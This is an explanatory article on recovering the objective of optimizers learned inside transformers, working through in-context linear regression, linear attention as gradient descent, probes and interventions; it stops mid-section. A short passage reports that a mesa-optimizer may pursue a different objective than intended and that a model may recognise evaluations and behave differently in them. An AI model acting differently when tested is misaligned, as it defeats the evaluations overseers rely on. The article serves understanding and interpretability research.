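# Recovering the objective of an optimizer found inside a neural network

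## What does it mean for a network to contain an optimizer with its own objective?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. To train it, developers choose a loss, a function that is small when the network's outputs are good and large when they are bad, and run an algorithm that changes the weights until the loss is low. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, sees no conceptual difference between this and fitting a straight line or a cubic curve to data points. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network only turns inputs into outputs.

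Some trained networks appear to do a second round of fitting when they process an input. If the input contains a list of examples, the network's predictions come very close to those of a regression model fitted to the same examples, even though the network's weights have not changed. One explanation is that training has produced a network that runs its own optimization algorithm as it processes the input. If so, the quantity this algorithm minimizes need not be the loss that the developers chose. Researchers have tried to identify this quantity, mostly in small transformers (the architecture behind large language models) that solve regression problems.

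### Learning from a prompt

In-context learning is the improvement of a model's predictions from examples in its input, with the weights unchanged. A language model that receives "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog" is doing it. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, replaced the words with numbers so that they could measure the ability exactly. Their prompts list inputs and outputs of a hidden function and end with a new input, the query:

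x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, x_query

A small prompt of this kind is 1, 1, 2, 1, 3. Inputs 1 and 2 both have output 1, and the network must predict the output for input 3. Suppose the network models the hidden function as a line through the origin, y = wx. No value of w fits both pairs, but the least-squares fit is w = 0.6, which gives an output of 1.8 for input 3.

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on much larger prompts, in which each input was a list of 20 numbers and each prompt had its own random linear function. With 20 examples, as many as there are unknowns, exact least squares has zero error, while the transformer's normalized squared error was 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error fell to 0.0006. It could not have done this by recalling functions from training, because even the closest of the 32 million functions it was trained on would give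 an error of around 0.2 on a new function. So the network has some general method for linear regression, but we can't tell which one from its low error alone.

### Attention, with and without the softmax

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. The vectors that an input produces inside the network are called its activations. For regression, it is convenient to put each input and its output in one token. The small prompt then becomes (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0), where the zero fills in for the missing answer.

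Self-attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies every token eᵢ by three weight matrices to get a key kᵢ, a query qᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then updates token j as follows:

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ vᵢ aᵢⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ·qⱼ) / Σₘ exp(kₘ·qⱼ)

Here P is another weight matrix, and the fraction is the softmax, which turns the key-query products into positive numbers that add up to one. A full transformer layer sums several such terms, called heads, and adds a small network that processes each token separately.

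Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out:

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·qⱼ)

This simplification is a real departure from the models people use. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that it might seem over-simplified. But it makes the output a sum of products of inputs and weights, which one can compare term by term with the output of a known algorithm.

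### One least-squares problem, worked through

The known algorithm is gradient descent, and the two points (1, 1) and (2, 1) are enough to show how it works. The squared-error loss of the line y = wx on these points is

L(w) = ½(w − 1)² + ½(2w − 1)²

Its gradient, the slope of the loss at w, is

(w − 1) + 2(2w − 1) = 5w − 3

The slope is zero at w = 0.6, the minimum. Gradient descent approaches this minimum by repeatedly stepping against the slope, w ← w − η(5w − 3), where η is the step size. From w = 0 with η = 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.3 and reduces the loss from 1 to 0.325, which is three quarters of the way to its minimum of 0.1.

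A preconditioner is a matrix A that multiplies the gradient before the step, w ← w − A∇L(w). With one parameter, A is just a number, and A = 1/5 is ideal here because it takes w from 0 to the minimum at 0.6 in one step. With several parameters, a preconditioner can also change the step's direction, which helps when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A regularizer adds a term to the loss that penalizes some parameter values. Adding ½w² to L makes the gradient 6w − 3 and moves the minimum from 0.6 to 0.5.

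All this bears on transformers because of a coincidence of form. After one step from w = 0, the prediction for the query is

η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query) = 0.1 × (1×1×3 + 1×2×3) = 0.9

That is a sum of outputs yᵢ weighted by products of inputs, and linear self-attention computes such a sum if the values carry the yᵢ and the keys and queries carry the x's. The layer can compute 0.9 directly, without ever computing w = 0.3. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) built on this resemblance between linear self-attention and gradient descent in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They proposed that transformers learn in context by gradient-based optimization of an inner loss, which the network constructs from the data in its prompt.

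### Two losses and two sets of parameters

There are two different losses here, and they are easy to confuse. The training loss is a function of the network's weights, usually written θ. In the regression experiments, it is the squared difference between the network's answer and the true answer for the query, averaged over many prompts. The developers specified this loss and minimized it during training, and it is not used in the network's computation afterward.

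The in-context loss, such as L(w) above, is the function that the network's own algorithm supposedly minimizes while it processes one prompt. Its argument w is the parameter of the implicit model, which is the small model that the network supposedly fits to its context. The loss depends only on the pairs in the prompt, since the network doesn't have the true answer for the query, and it changes with every prompt.

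The implicit model's parameters are therefore not among the network's weights. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) describes them as a kind of fast weights, specific to one sequence and held in the transformer's short-term memory. The team trained transformers to predict the next item of a sequence, so the input was not already sorted into pairs. In their account, the early layers join each item to the one before it, which produces an in-context training set of input-target pairs, and the later layers fit the implicit model to these pairs. In a talk on this work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) compared the simplest version to a window that slides along the sequence.

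The training loss and the in-context loss can differ in form even when training has gone perfectly. Suppose the hidden w in the training prompts comes from a bell curve centered on zero and the outputs contain some noise. The best guess for w is then a little closer to zero than the least-squares fit, and it exactly minimizes a loss with a regularizer. The training loss has no regularizer, but the network that does best on it behaves as if it were minimizing an in-context loss that has one. Knowing the training loss from the developers' code is therefore not enough to determine what the network minimizes.

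The literature's terms are easy to misread. Ahn and colleagues use "in-context loss" for the function they minimize over the network's weights, which is the training loss as defined above.

### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The standard vocabulary for trained networks that themselves optimize comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under its definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The training algorithm, which searches through possible weights, is called the base optimizer. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), and the objective it uses in its search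 is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, not to a separate agent inside it.

The definition depends on a system's internal process, so good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The person who designed it did the searching. They use the term "behavioral objective" for whatever a system appears to optimize, judging only by its behaviour. Every system has a behavioral objective, but a bottle cap's may be no more than "behave as this bottle cap behaves", which is useless to know.

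In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define. He mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative, then explained that the 2019 paper deliberately took a mechanistic approach. The paper acknowledges that without a general and precise definition, it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

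In the regression case, the space of possibilities is the set of values of w, the search is one or more gradient steps, and the mesa-objective is the in-context loss. Von Oswald and both groups of colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" in this sense. The case fits the requirement of explicit representation less well, and it is disputed whether a loss hard-coded in the weights meets it.

Safety researchers care about the mesa-objective because it can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. Its behaviour in training would not reveal this problem. More tests help only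 up to a point, because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a model may have learned to recognize evaluations and to act differently in them. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also treats the objectives of language models as opaque, because several objectives can fit the same behaviour. The method it proposes therefore infers a probability distribution over objectives rather than a single objective.

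A transformer that fits a line is harmless, but it makes a good test case because researchers know the right answer to the problem it solves and can check a proposed objective against it. Von Oswald acknowledged in the talk that the setting was a toy and that the group did not really study the question in language models. Still, if a method fails to recover the objective here, there is little reason to expect it to work on anything larger.

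### The recovery problem

The problem is to recover the optimizer's objective from the network's weights, its outputs, and its activations on any inputs we choose. The answer should be a function L(w; C), where w is the implicit model's parameters and C is the context.

But the loss alone is not enough to predict an output. Fully minimizing the loss for the two points gives w = 0.6, while one small step gives 0.3. A usable answer therefore also specifies the in-context training set, the form of the implicit model, and the procedure (the starting point, the number of steps and any preconditioner).

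For any network, we can define a loss as the squared distance between a candidate output and the network's actual output. The network minimizes this loss perfectly, in the same trivial sense that a bottle cap perfectly optimizes for behaving like itself. We should rule out this kind of loss as the network's objective because using it requires running the network first, so it can't help us predict the network's output.

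The natural test of a recovered loss is how well it predicts the network's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. A recovered loss should therefore predict the network's outputs on new contexts, including contexts unlike those in training, and after an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the weights or activations. For example, under the account that the network makes one step of size 0.1 from w = 0, changing the output stored for the second pair from 1 to 3 before that step must raise the answer to the query from 0.9 to 2.1. A different number would count against the account.

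Interventions matter because probes, the other common tool, are weaker. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. If a probe could predict the current value of w after each layer, for instance, that would show that the activations carry the information. Sharkey and colleagues warn that it would not show that the network uses it, and they recommend using probes only to suggest hypotheses to test by other means.

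Even good evidence can fit more than one candidate loss. A loss is identifiable from the evidence if no other loss explains the same weights, activations or behaviour. On the points (1, 1) and (2, 1), a single step of size 1/6 on the plain loss and full minimization of the regularized loss both end at w = 0.5, so both give the answer 1.5 to the query. A context with the pair (1, 1) given twice distinguishes them, because the single step then ends at w = 1/3 and the full minimization at w = 2/3. It is harder to say how far such extra evidence narrows the candidates in general.

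### Three claims about the loss

The statement that a network "minimizes a loss in context" can mean at least three things.

- The stored-loss claim: some part of the weights or activations represents the loss, and the network's algorithm makes use of it. Changing that part in the right way would make the same algorithm minimize something else.
- The gradient claim: from layer to layer, the implicit model changes as it would under steps along the gradient of the loss, perhaps with a preconditioner. Nothing in the network has to equal the value of the loss.
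- The as-if claim: the network's outputs match those of a model that minimizes the loss, whatever happens inside.

None of the three guarantees the others. A network that takes one small step on the two-point problem follows the gradient exactly but ends at w = 0.3, so it does not behave as if it had minimized the loss. A network could also reach the minimum, w = 3/5, with no gradient step by dividing the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ by the sum of the squares xᵢ². And a network that stored the loss could use it to compare a few candidate values of w and keep the best, again without a gradient.

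Garg and colleagues compare only errors and predictions, so their results support only the as-if claim. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input-output behaviour may carry out radically different computations. In-context regression can also be described without a loss. *Context Collapse* (2026) separates theories on which transformers emulate gradient descent from theories on which they perform Bayesian inference, meaning that they start from assumptions about which functions are likely and revise them as examples arrive. For linear regression with a bell-curve assumption about w, the Bayesian estimate and the minimum of the regularized loss are the same, so matching outputs cannot favour one description over the other. Evidence for the gradient claim therefore has to come from inside the network. A network with a single layer of linear self-attention has few enough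 weights to compare one by one with the formula for a gradient step.

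## How can a loss be read from the weights of a one-layer network?

Von Oswald and colleagues made this comparison in a December 2022 preprint, published the following year at the machine-learning conference ICML. The result is early and concerns a very small network, but readers can follow every step from the weights to the loss. The team first worked out by hand which weights would make a layer of linear self-attention perform a gradient step. They then trained a layer in the usual way and checked whether it had learned those weights.

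### Choosing the weights by hand

As before, each context token is a pair eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The implicit model is linear, y = Wx, and the candidate loss is the mean squared error over the N examples:

L(W) = 1/(2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One gradient step of size η from starting weights W₀ changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The hand-chosen matrices consist of blocks. The top rows and left columns belong to the x part of a token, the bottom rows and right columns to the y part. With a semicolon between rows, they are:

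W_K = W_Q = ( I, 0 ; 0, 0 )

W_V = ( 0, 0 ; W₀, −I )

P = (η/N) I

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The key and query matrices keep x and delete y, so the product of key i and query j is just xᵢ·xⱼ. The value matrix turns token i into (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ), which is the starting model's error on example i. Putting both into the formula for linear self-attention gives, for token j,

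(xⱼ, yⱼ) ← (xⱼ, yⱼ) + (η/N) Σᵢ (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔW xⱼ)

The sum is the same as in ΔW, but with the opposite sign and applied to xⱼ. So the layer leaves every input unchanged and subtracts from each output the change that one gradient step would make to the model's prediction at that input.

The layer changes the data instead of the model, but moving a target toward a prediction leaves the same error as moving the prediction toward the target by the same amount. In the two-point problem from before, with W₀ = 0 and η/N = 0.1, ΔW is 0.3 and the tokens (1, 1) and (2, 1) become (1, 0.7) and (2, 0.4). The old model w = 0 has a summed loss of 0.325 on the new points, the same as the loss of w = 0.3 on the original ones.

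The query token's y slot must start at −W₀x_query. The update then turns it into −(W₀ + ΔW)x_query, and a final multiplication by −1 gives the prediction. The sum over i must also exclude the query, because the query is not a training example. If W₀ = 0, neither requirement needs special handling, because the slot starts at zero and the query's value vector is also zero, so the query adds nothing to the sum.

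### Running the construction backwards

Now suppose that we have a trained layer and want to know what it does. There is little point in looking at the four matrices one at a time, because the output depends only on the products P W_V and W_KᵀW_Q, and many different matrices have the same products. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, narrow this down further. If the query's slot starts at zero, only the bottom row of P W_V and the left columns of W_KᵀW_Q affect the answer. For a single output, we can write them as

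P W_V = ( ·, · ; b, c )

W_KᵀW_Q = ( A, · ; a, · )

where A is a square matrix, a and b are rows as long as an input, c is a number, and the dots are blocks we can ignore. The layer then adds this to the query's slot:

Σᵢ (b·xᵢ + c yᵢ)(xᵢᵀA x_query + yᵢ a·x_query)

The construction is the special case in which a is zero and A is the identity. The reading goes through the blocks in turn:

1. Check that a is zero. If it isn't, the output generally contains squares of the yᵢ. A gradient step on squared error from a fixed start is linear in the yᵢ, so in that case the candidate loss is wrong.
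2. Check that A is a multiple of the identity, βI. If it is some other matrix, the layer may be multiplying the gradient by a learned preconditioner, which makes it harder to say what the loss is.
3. Read the step size as −cβ. Only this product means anything, since doubling one matrix product and halving the other changes nothing.
4. Read the starting weights as W₀ = −b/c.
5. Write down the loss: squared error of a linear model on the pairs in the context, with one step of the size and from the start just found.

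The step size has a minus sign because of the flip at the end. Without that flip, a layer that takes the same step has a positive c and a step size of cβ. The formula for W₀ is the same either way.

Even when every check succeeds, the weights contain only η/N, not η itself, so they can't distinguish a summed loss from a mean loss with a larger step. For two examples, a step of 0.1 on the summed loss and a step of 0.2 on the mean loss produce the same update.

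### A reading with numbers

If inputs and outputs are single numbers, all the matrices are 2×2. Suppose that training has produced these:

W_K = ( 1, 0 ; 1, 0 )

W_Q = ( 3, 0 ; −1, 0 )

W_V = ( 0.005, −0.025 ; −0.005, 0.025 )

P = ( 1, 1 ; 1, −1 )

None of them looks much like the hand-chosen version, but the products do:

W_KᵀW_Q = ( 2, 0 ; 0, 0 )

P W_V = ( 0, 0 ; 0.01, −0.05 )

The block a is zero and β is 2, so the step size is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 and the starting weight is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The weights can therefore be read as one step of size 0.1, from w = 0.2, on the loss ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

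We can test this on the points (1, 1) and (2, 1) with the query 3. The gradient 5w − 3 is −2 at the start, so the step should take w to 0.4 and the answer should be 1.2. In the layer, the query's slot starts at −0.2 × 3 = −0.6. The first token adds (0.01 − 0.05) × 2 × 1 × 3 = −0.24 and the second adds (0.02 − 0.05) × 2 × 2 × 3 = −0.36. The slot ends at −1.2, and flipping the sign gives 1.2, as expected. The query token has to be left out of the sum, because including it would change the answer to 0.12.

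The starting weight is the least certain part of the reading. In the usual set-up, the query's slot holds a zero, and the layer described above outputs 0.6, which is only the change in the prediction. In the proof in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023), the outputs of a stack of such layers likewise track how far the weights have moved from the start, not their current values.

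This also limits what the layer can learn. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) studies tasks whose hidden weights vary around a non-zero average. That average would be the natural starting point, but linear attention can't start there unless a small linear network follows it. With 40 examples, inputs of 20 numbers, and hidden weights that average 10 in every coordinate with a variance of 1, the paper's bound puts the extra squared error of the best attention-only layer above 32. Ignoring the examples and always predicting with the average weights would give an error of 20.

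### Trained layers against the construction

The training tasks of von Oswald and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their hidden functions average to zero. Each prompt had ten noiseless examples of a new linear function. Each input was a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and each output was a single number. For comparison, the team built a control layer with the hand-chosen weights and W₀ = 0, and tuned its only free parameter, the step size, on 10,000 tasks.

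The team compared the two layers on another 10,000 tasks. They measured the difference between the layers' predictions, then compared the layers' sensitivities, which are the derivatives of each prediction with respect to the query input. For a linear prediction, these derivatives are the weights of the implicit model, so comparing them shows how similar the models are that the two layers fit to a prompt. The team measured both the cosine similarity of the sensitivities, which is 1 if they point the same way, and the size of their difference. Over about 5,000 training steps, the cosine similarity rose to almost 1, and the differences in predictions and sensitivities fell to almost zero. The two layers also had the same loss, about 0.2.

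The trained layer matches a single step toward the minimum of the in-context loss, including the error of 0.2 that such a step leaves. If the layer had minimized the loss, it would have no error, because exact least squares has none with ten noiseless examples and ten unknowns. This is evidence for the earlier gradient claim and against the as-if claim.

Because matching predictions don't show which algorithm the layer uses, the team also looked at the weights. They divided W_KᵀW_Q by the mean of its diagonal, multiplied P W_V by the same number, and plotted the results, which showed the pattern of the construction. They then averaged the trained and hand-chosen products entry by entry, and the averaged layer had the same loss as the two originals. The plots seem to be the better evidence, because in a layer this simple, the average has to work once the relevant blocks agree.

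The tests outside the training range are harder to pass by accident. Von Oswald and colleagues drew inputs from ranges between half and twice as wide as in training, and separately rescaled the hidden functions. They also tried normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, which were not used in training. The trained layer's loss tracked the control's in every test, even where both performed poorly.

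The networks did badly on large inputs, as we would expect if they were taking a fixed gradient step. If we triple the inputs of the two-point problem, so that the points are (3, 1) and (6, 1), a step of 0.1 from zero goes to w = 0.9, far past the minimum at 0.2, and raises the loss from 1 to about 11. A network that solved least squares exactly would return w = 0.2.

In another test, the team applied the layer repeatedly, although it had learned to make only one update. Both layers diverged quickly with full-size updates. When the team multiplied each update by 0.75, both losses fell steadily and identically for 50 steps.

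The match depends on the number of training tasks. The trained layer did not align with the gradient step when training reused the same 128 tasks, but it aligned almost perfectly with more than 2,048.

### How surprising is the match?

Proofs published in 2023 make it less likely that the result was a coincidence. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma showed in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that if the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the one-layer linear network with the lowest training loss performs exactly one step of gradient descent on a least-squares loss. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed that training reaches this solution, at least from a suitable starting point and with infinitely small training steps.

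Symmetry explains most of the zeros. A hidden function and its negative are equally likely, and swapping them flips the sign of every output yᵢ and of the correct prediction. The terms in the layer's output that contain no yᵢ, or contain its square, don't change sign. They can only add error, so the best layer has a and b equal to zero, which removes them. The input coordinates are also interchangeable, so A is a multiple of the identity.

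The step size also follows from the task. If each prompt has N examples and each input is d numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the step size that minimises the mean loss is N/(N + d + 1). The same formula appears in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025). With N = d = 10, it is about 0.48. Training fixes this value in the weights, so we can use it to predict behaviour that would be hard to guess from ordinary prompts. Suppose the layer divides its sum by the current number of examples, as in the analysis by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett. On a prompt with thousands of examples, its answers should then settle at about 48% of the correct value, however many more we add.

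But Mahankali and colleagues also proved that the best layer can take the same kind of step when the training task is nonlinear. If the outputs come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network, then under mild symmetry conditions the best layer still takes one step on the squared error of a *linear* model. So the recovered loss may reflect what a layer of linear attention can compute more than what its training task required, and it is not good evidence that the layer had learned its task was linear.

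### What the researchers knew beforehand

The reading worked because the team began with a candidate loss and looked for its gradient in the weights. Starting from the weights without a candidate is much harder. We could still multiply out the matrices and find that the layer computes a sum of outputs weighted by xᵢ·x_query, but that formula alone doesn't determine the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues note that with W₀ = 0 it is also a form of kernel smoothing, a method that averages known outputs according to how similar their inputs are to the query. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) shows that for classification the same kind of sum gives one gradient step on a different loss, cross-entropy.

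They also knew the task well enough to generate as many prompts as they liked, tune the control's step size on them, and compare both layers with a perfect answer. If the best predictor is unknown, a gap between a trained layer and the control is hard to interpret, because the candidate loss may be wrong, the step size may be badly tuned, or training may not have finished. Unfinished training was a real possibility even here, since some runs made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly fell to that of the gradient step.

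Leaving out the softmax also mattered, because when von Oswald and colleagues put it back, a single head could not match the gradient step. Two heads came much closer, but each head's key-query matrix had sizeable off-diagonal entries, which cancelled only when the team added the two matrices with the right scaling. Someone who read only one head would therefore have rejected the correct account.

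Later theory suggests that softmax is less of an obstacle when prompts are long. According to *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025), a softmax layer trains much like a linear one if the prompt is long enough. In *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026), the output of a single softmax head can approach the direction of one gradient step from zero as the number of examples grows. Neither result helps much with prompts of ten examples.

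The most restrictive condition is probably the token format. On their conference poster, von Oswald and colleagues write that linear attention can implement the step "if presented with correctly pre-processed data", which means that each token already contains an input x and its output y. We can interpret the blocks of the matrices only because we know which part of a token is x and which is y.

Even a small change to the network can make it impossible to read the loss from the attention weights alone. For a sine-curve task, the team put a small nonlinear network m in front of the attention layer. The construction then gives a gradient step on the squared error of W m(xᵢ), so writing down the loss also requires knowing m.

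If inputs and outputs arrive in separate tokens, a single layer of linear attention cannot form the products yᵢxᵢ needed for the gradient, so the block-by-block reading fails. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts. It matched one gradient step rather than two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its loss fell to that of the gradient step, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token. They took this as evidence that the first layer copies each output into the token of its input, and that only the second layer takes the step. If so, the in-context training set exists only in the activations between the two layers, and the second layer's weights are not enough to recover the loss.

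## What do activations and behaviour reveal in deeper networks?

Reading the weights block by block doesn't scale to deep networks. Each layer of linear attention multiplies its inputs together, and the next layer multiplies the results, so a six-layer network computes a polynomial of very high degree, with too many terms to compare with gradient descent by eye. Researchers have instead looked in the activations for quantities an optimizer would need, or compared the network's outputs with those of known algorithms.

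The fullest attempt is *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, in which von Oswald and colleagues moved from regression prompts to sequences, and from one layer to as many as seven. Each sequence starts from a random vector, and a hidden linear rule produces every later item:

sₜ₊₁ = W\*sₜ + noise

W\* is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). It is new for every sequence, so the network can't memorize it and has to infer it from the items it has seen. The training loss is the squared error of the network's next-item predictions. The team's candidate for the in-context loss is

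Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where Φ is the implicit model and the sum covers the items up to time t. The team also trained networks on harder sequences, in which the network saw only part of each state or the hidden rule was nonlinear.

They had a good reason to choose this loss, since its minimum is the maximum-likelihood estimate of W\*, and a good predictor should come close to that estimate. But they chose it before they examined any network. They then tested whether networks fit this loss and did not search for a different one.

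### How the network builds its training set

The candidate loss sums over pairs of neighbouring items, but each input token contains only one item. So if the account is right, an early layer should copy each item into the token after it, much as the first layer of the two-layer regression network seemed to join outputs to their inputs.

To test this, the team trained linear probes to recover earlier items from the first attention layer's output at position 50. In a seven-layer softmax transformer, the probes recovered item 49 almost perfectly, and their error rose quickly for older items. Consistent with this, the first layer's attention, averaged over 2,048 sequences, went almost entirely to the current and previous positions, whatever the items were.

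If the hidden state has more numbers than a single observation, the network has to stack several observations before a linear rule can predict the next one. In a network trained on such sequences, probes could recover items 46 to 49. When the rule was nonlinear, probes on the early layers became better at recovering the nonlinear features that generated the sequence. In both cases, the pairs in the in-context training set aren't the raw items, so squared error on the raw items would be the wrong loss.

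A probe for earlier items assumes only that the loss compares items that are close together, so it can't distinguish, for example, squared error from absolute error. The same copying is also the first half of an induction head, a circuit that doesn't fit a linear model but finds earlier items similar to the current one and predicts whatever came after them.

### Different pairs, different loss

Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the trained networks a task they had never seen, regression prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, with each input and each output in its own token. The networks improved with more examples but did worse than a proper regression. The team traced the shortfall to the first layer's copying, which joins every item to the one before it. This pairs each input with its own output, but also pairs each output with the next, unrelated input, so a list of n examples contains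 n − 1 spurious pairs.

The two-point problem from the opening section shows the effect. Written as a sequence, the points (1, 1) and (2, 1) are 1, 1, 2, 1. Joining neighbours gives the two correct pairs and also (1, 2), so the loss becomes

½(w − 1)² + ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 1)²

The minimum moves from 0.6 to 5/6, and the answer for the query 3 changes from 1.8 to 2.5. If the network also pairs the last output with the query, it adds the pair (1, 3), and the minimum moves to 8/7.

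In the team's regression task, the inputs are standard normal and W\* is orthogonal, so inputs and outputs have the same spread. About half of the pairs follow W\*, and the rest consist of independent vectors, for which the best linear map is zero. With many examples, the minimum of the loss therefore approaches ½W\*, which makes the predictions half as large as they should be.

As a control, the team ran ordinary least squares on the same mixture of correct and spurious pairs. Its error curve was similar to the network's, including a brief rise before falling. This is probably the most convincing behavioural evidence in the paper, because the account explains a specific mistake and not just good performance. When the team then placed a separator token between examples and tuned that token but not the network's weights, the error fell considerably.

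The in-context training set is part of the objective. The intended loss and the loss with spurious pairs are both the squared error of a linear model, but they have different minima. Anyone who recovers the form of the loss but not which inputs are paired with which targets will predict the wrong answers when the input format changes.

### Sixteen numbers per head

To study the later layers separately, the team trained linear-attention networks on tokens that already contained both neighbouring items. A single layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer network, the products of the weight matrices consisted of blocks that were close to multiples of the identity matrix. The team replaced each block with the identity times the block's average diagonal entry, which reduced the parameters per head from 3,200 to 16. The compressed network had almost the same loss as the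 original, and so did a network whose weights were the average of the two.

This is a nearly complete description of what the network computes, but the team found it hard to interpret as optimization and could not match it exactly to an optimizer they had built by hand.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Take the two-point problem again and let c = Σxᵢyᵢ = 3 and S = Σxᵢ² = 5. Two gradient steps from zero, with sizes η₁ and η₂, give

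w = (η₁ + η₂)c − η₁η₂Sc

Suppose we find a network that computes w = 0.2c − 0.01Sc. Two gradient steps of size 0.1 produce this rule, since the step sizes have a sum of 0.2 and a product of 0.01. If the second coefficient were 0.02, the rule would be just as short, but it couldn't be two plain gradient steps on this loss, because no two real numbers have a sum of 0.2 and a product of 0.02. A few coefficients are enough to run an algorithm, but calling it optimization also requires finding a loss and a procedure that produce those coefficients. A network with six layers and several heads in each has far more coefficients than this example.

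### Probing for an optimizer's intermediate results

Since the compressed description didn't lead to a loss, the team returned to probes, which they designed around their hand-built optimizer. This optimizer isn't simply a stack of gradient steps. In a sequence, each position sees only the items before it, and stacking one-step layers under that restriction produces a biased and probably slower algorithm. In the alternative construction, the early layers leave the implicit model alone and transform the current input, which gradually approaches

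(Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ

where λ sets the strength of a regularizer. A final layer then takes one gradient step, which lands on the minimum of the regularized loss.

In the two-point problem without a regularizer, the ideal transformed query is 3/5 = 0.6, and the final layer multiplies it by c = 3 to get the correct answer, 1.8. Suppose the transformed query passes through 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 on its way to 0.6. Stopping at these points would give the answers 0.9, 1.35 and 1.575. Ordinary gradient descent on w, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, produces the same three answers. So we can't tell from the outputs whether a network improves its model or its query, but we could tell from the activations, because in the construction there is no implicit model to find until the last layer.

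Von Oswald and colleagues used two kinds of probe on each layer's activations, one to predict the true next item and the other to predict the transformed input. Both became more accurate with depth and with longer contexts, in the six-layer linear network and in ordinary softmax transformers. They concluded that the trained networks use a hybrid algorithm, which reduces the loss from layer to layer while improving the preconditioning.

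The next-item probe is weak evidence for any particular loss. It requires no assumption about the in-context loss, and its accuracy would improve with depth in any network that refines its prediction gradually. The probe for the transformed input is more specific, because its target only makes sense if the loss is the regularized squared error of a linear model. But that target was a six-step approximation of the inverse, so it came from the hypothesized algorithm as well as the hypothesized loss. Without an intervention, neither probe shows that the network uses the decoded value.

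### Replacing layers and counting steps

The constructions use linear attention, whereas ordinary transformers use softmax. To measure how much this matters, the team trained a linear layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer, then replaced the softmax layer with it. When the items had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first had little effect on the network's error. The first layer could not be replaced this way, which fits its role of copying single tokens, since that requires sharply focused attention.

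Unlike a probe, this experiment changes the network. It counts against the idea that the later layers work as an induction head, which depends on the softmax to pick out the best match. The experiment requires no assumption about the loss, but it doesn't identify one either, because linear attention is compatible with several losses, as the one-layer case showed.

The team also compared transformers with three and seven layers to three and seven steps of the hand-built optimizer. The error curves were nearly the same at every context length. The team had tuned the optimizer to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformer, so the agreement isn't a result of fitting one to the other. (A hybrid network with an attention layer built to solve least squares exactly did better still.)

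This comparison assumes more than any of the others. The optimizer is given the squared-error loss, a linear model and the correct pairs. For the harder sequences, it is also given the right number of stacked observations or the true nonlinear features. The curves show average errors, so two methods with matching curves could still make different predictions for individual sequences.

### Matching a network to textbook algorithms

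Another approach is to see which known algorithm gives the same answers as the network, without examining the network's internals. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) did this for transformers trained on regression prompts with inputs of eight numbers. Their main network had 16 layers.

They measured agreement in two ways. The simpler measure is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the algorithm's. For the other, they kept the examples fixed and fitted a linear model to the network's predictions on many queries. They took the coefficients of that fit as the weights of the implicit model and compared them with the algorithm's weights.

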